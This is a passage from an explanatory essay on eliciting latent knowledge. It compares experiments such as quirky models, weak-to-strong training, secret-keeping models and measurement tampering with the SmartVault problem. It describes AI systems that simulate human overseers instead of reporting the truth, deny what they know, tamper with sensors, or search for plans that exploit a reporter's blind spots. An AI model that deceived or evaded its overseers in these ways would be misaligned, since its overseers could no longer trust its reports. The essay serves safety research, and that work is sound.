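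The reply is correct about a single training run, but researchers usually do many runs and check the withheld true answers between them. Suppose they try ten methods, each with an independent 10% chance of producing an honest reporter. There is a 65% chance that at least one method works, and they can use the true answers to identify it. An overseer without the answers would have to pick a method at random, with a 10% chance of success.

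Using the correct answers even once can matter. In one of their tests, Mallen and colleagues trained CCS, the method that uses no labels, on all the questions and used the correct answers to decide which of its two groups was "true". This was a single choice between two options, but the wrong one would have turned 80% accuracy into 20%.

The model may also have been taught the truth before anyone trained a reporter. Mallen and colleagues' probes were not trained on the answers to Bob's hard questions, but the quirky models had already been trained to give true answers to questions of the same kind for Alice.

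Hiding known answers also doesn't make the questions representative of those humans can't check. Somebody was able to find every hidden answer, so models may reach these answers by familiar reasoning. But they don't always do so. One network learned to tell patients' sex from photographs of the retina, which eye specialists could not do, even though the patients' files recorded it. A reporter that simulated the best specialist looking at the photograph would have failed a test graded from the files.

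So people can find an answer by one method while the model finds it by another that they cannot follow. This considerably weakens the dilemma, because ELK needs only ordinary answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

A test graded from patients' files shows only that the reporter agrees with the files. A reporter that predicts the files' contents would score as well as one that reports the patient's sex. If researchers had trained the reporter on the files, they could not tell which it was doing until a file was wrong. If they kept the files out of training, they did not directly reward the reporter for predicting them, so its agreement is better evidence that it reports the patient's sex.

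### Human errors and human text

Burns and colleagues named two important differences between their weak-to-strong experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, either of which could make their results look too good.

First, future models may find it easier to imitate their overseers. Nobody had trained the large models in the experiments to predict the mistakes of small ones. A future model that learns from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. Such a model would already have most of the abilities needed to simulate a human, and training on human labels might only have to bring them out.

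They suggested checking how much this matters by having people with the knowledge of eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models. If the results resembled those obtained with small models as supervisors, this difference would be less worrying.

Second, the large models had probably been trained on human text that contained much of the tested knowledge. One of the language tasks consisted of simple science questions, and the same or similar questions had very likely appeared in the training data. Training on text that states a fact teaches a model to put that fact into words. Superhuman knowledge may instead come from trial and error or from finding patterns in data, without anyone having written it down.

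Burns and colleagues tested whether a student could succeed without this advantage in a small experiment with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images alone. The newer model did much better than AlexNet, although it had never seen a label before this training. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having learned from human text. But the labels still named categories that people had chosen, so the experiment did not test concepts foreign to people.

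### How researchers put the knowledge there

Implanted knowledge may be harder or easier to elicit than knowledge a model learned in the ordinary way, for reasons unrelated to ELK. Slocum and colleagues examined what their probes used to pick out implanted falsehoods and found that part of the signal came from features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some of these falsehoods somewhat as it represents things people imagine.

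The researchers also implanted true facts in the same way and required the probes to class those as true, so a probe that only detected invented documents would have failed. This makes it more likely that the model stores at least some falsehoods differently from truths, though not necessarily that it disbelieves them.

They also tried editing particular weights in the network to change one fact at a time. The edited models often gave the new fact in one setting but did not use it in others. Researchers running an ELK experiment on such a model would be looking for a belief that the model may hold only in certain sentences.

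A method's score depends partly on how the experimenters made the gap. Mallen and colleagues usually trained the error into a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged. When they retrained the whole network instead, the share of the gap recovered by their best probe fell from 76% to 69%, and another probe's share fell from 68% to 57%. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share recovered by CCS from 67% to roughly zero.

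### Five properties of the real problem

The table compares the experiments with the SmartVault. "Foreign concepts" are concepts the overseer lacks. The fifth column shows whose answer the training rewards.

| Experiment | Truth kept out of training? | Knowledge learned, not implanted? | Foreign concepts? | Reward for the human's answer? | Answers in language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartVault | Yes | Yes | In the worst case | Yes | Yes |
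| Sandwiching | No training, but participants saw the answers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | Yes, within each run | Yes | No | For a small model's answer | No, labels and chess moves |
| Hidden-passage debate | Yes | No, the debater reads it | No | No, for persuading the judge | Yes |
| Measurement tampering | Yes, on untrusted examples | Yes | No | For the sensors' answer | No |
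| Evaluation-Conditioned Training (sums) | No | Yes | No | In about half the examples | Yes |
| Quirky models | Only from the probe | Mostly | No | For Bob's answer | No |
| Secret-keeping models | Only from the auditor | No | No | No, for denial | Yes |
| Censored models | Yes, on censored subjects | Yes | No | For the censor's answer | Yes |
| Implanted false facts | No reporter | No | No | No | Yes |
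| Chess engines | No reporter | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Every experiment lacks at least one of the five properties, so the objection's third premise is true of all of them. Foreign concepts are the rarest property. Only the engines might have them, and engines neither answer in language nor learn from people's approval.

Nobody knows how much this omission matters. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether matching a model's concepts to human ones made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it is 5%, experiments without foreign concepts could cover most of the problem. They were also sceptical of research that assumes the matching problem is solved to work on the rest, because the main difficulty might lie between the two parts.

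The missing properties are compatible with one another. An experiment that trained a reporter for AlphaZero on club players' judgements would have all five to some degree, though its questions would be limited to chess.

It would still leave out the AI's search for plans that look good, which could find the few plans a reporter gets wrong. Burns and colleagues left for future work a related test in which another model trains against the reward model and may learn to exploit its errors.

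### What failure and success show

A method that fails on an easier version of a problem will probably fail on the harder one too. Christiano and colleagues reasoned this way about their simplified predictor, and thought it would be strange for a reporter to fail on it yet work on a real, messy network. Success on the easier version is weaker evidence, because the method can rely on something that the real problem lacks.

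Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 20% chance of working on the real problem. Suppose also that 90% of methods that would work there pass the laboratory test, as do 60% of methods that would not. If the method fails the test, its chance of working falls to about 6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 27%.

The best argument against relying on failures is that a weak model may represent the truth less clearly, which can make the test harder for the method even though overseers can check more of what the model says. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. A method might therefore fail on every model small enough to study cheaply and then work on a larger one.

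The way researchers create a gap can also make a good method fail, for instance if implanting a fact leaves the model confused about what is real. Suppose such side effects reduced the pass rate of methods that would work on the real problem from 90% to 65%. Failing the test would then lower the developer's estimate that the method works only from 20% to about 18%. A failure is strong evidence against a method only when the experimenters have shown that the model had the knowledge and have ruled out side effects of their own training.

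It is safest to assume that success on a manufactured gap carries over to the real problem only as far as the two share properties. If a large model answers correctly where its small supervisor's labels are wrong, this is evidence that training on faulty labels can bring out knowledge the supervisor lacks. It is much weaker evidence about human mistakes, because a future model may be able to predict them.

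This rule may be too strict for methods that never use the missing property. But a method that needs no human labels can still depend on which questions its users choose, and people may choose easy ones because they know the answers. CCS uses no human labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When they trained it on all the questions, as its inventors had intended, it recovered only 15%. One possible reason is that the mixture gave CCS another prominent pattern to find, as the words "banana" and "shed" did.

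A series of tests can show that a method is approaching failure while it still works. In the example of the penalty on length, the human simulator's description was 100 times as long as the honest reporter's for the smallest predictor, but only 10 times as long for the next. The honest reporter won both times, but an experimenter who measured the lengths, and didn't just record the winner, would have seen its advantage shrinking and could have predicted roughly when it would disappear. Christiano and colleagues hoped that theory would tell experimenters what to measure before a method fails.

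An incomplete solution can also be useful. Christiano and colleagues said that in practice they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. They warned that this would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

Extra reporters help less the more their mistakes overlap. If two reporters each miss 20% of thefts, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the same thefts fool both. Experimenters can measure this overlap with a manufactured gap, but only for tricks that somebody has thought of. If the AI uses a trick that no human could understand, every human simulator in the group will miss it, even if they were trained with different data and penalties.
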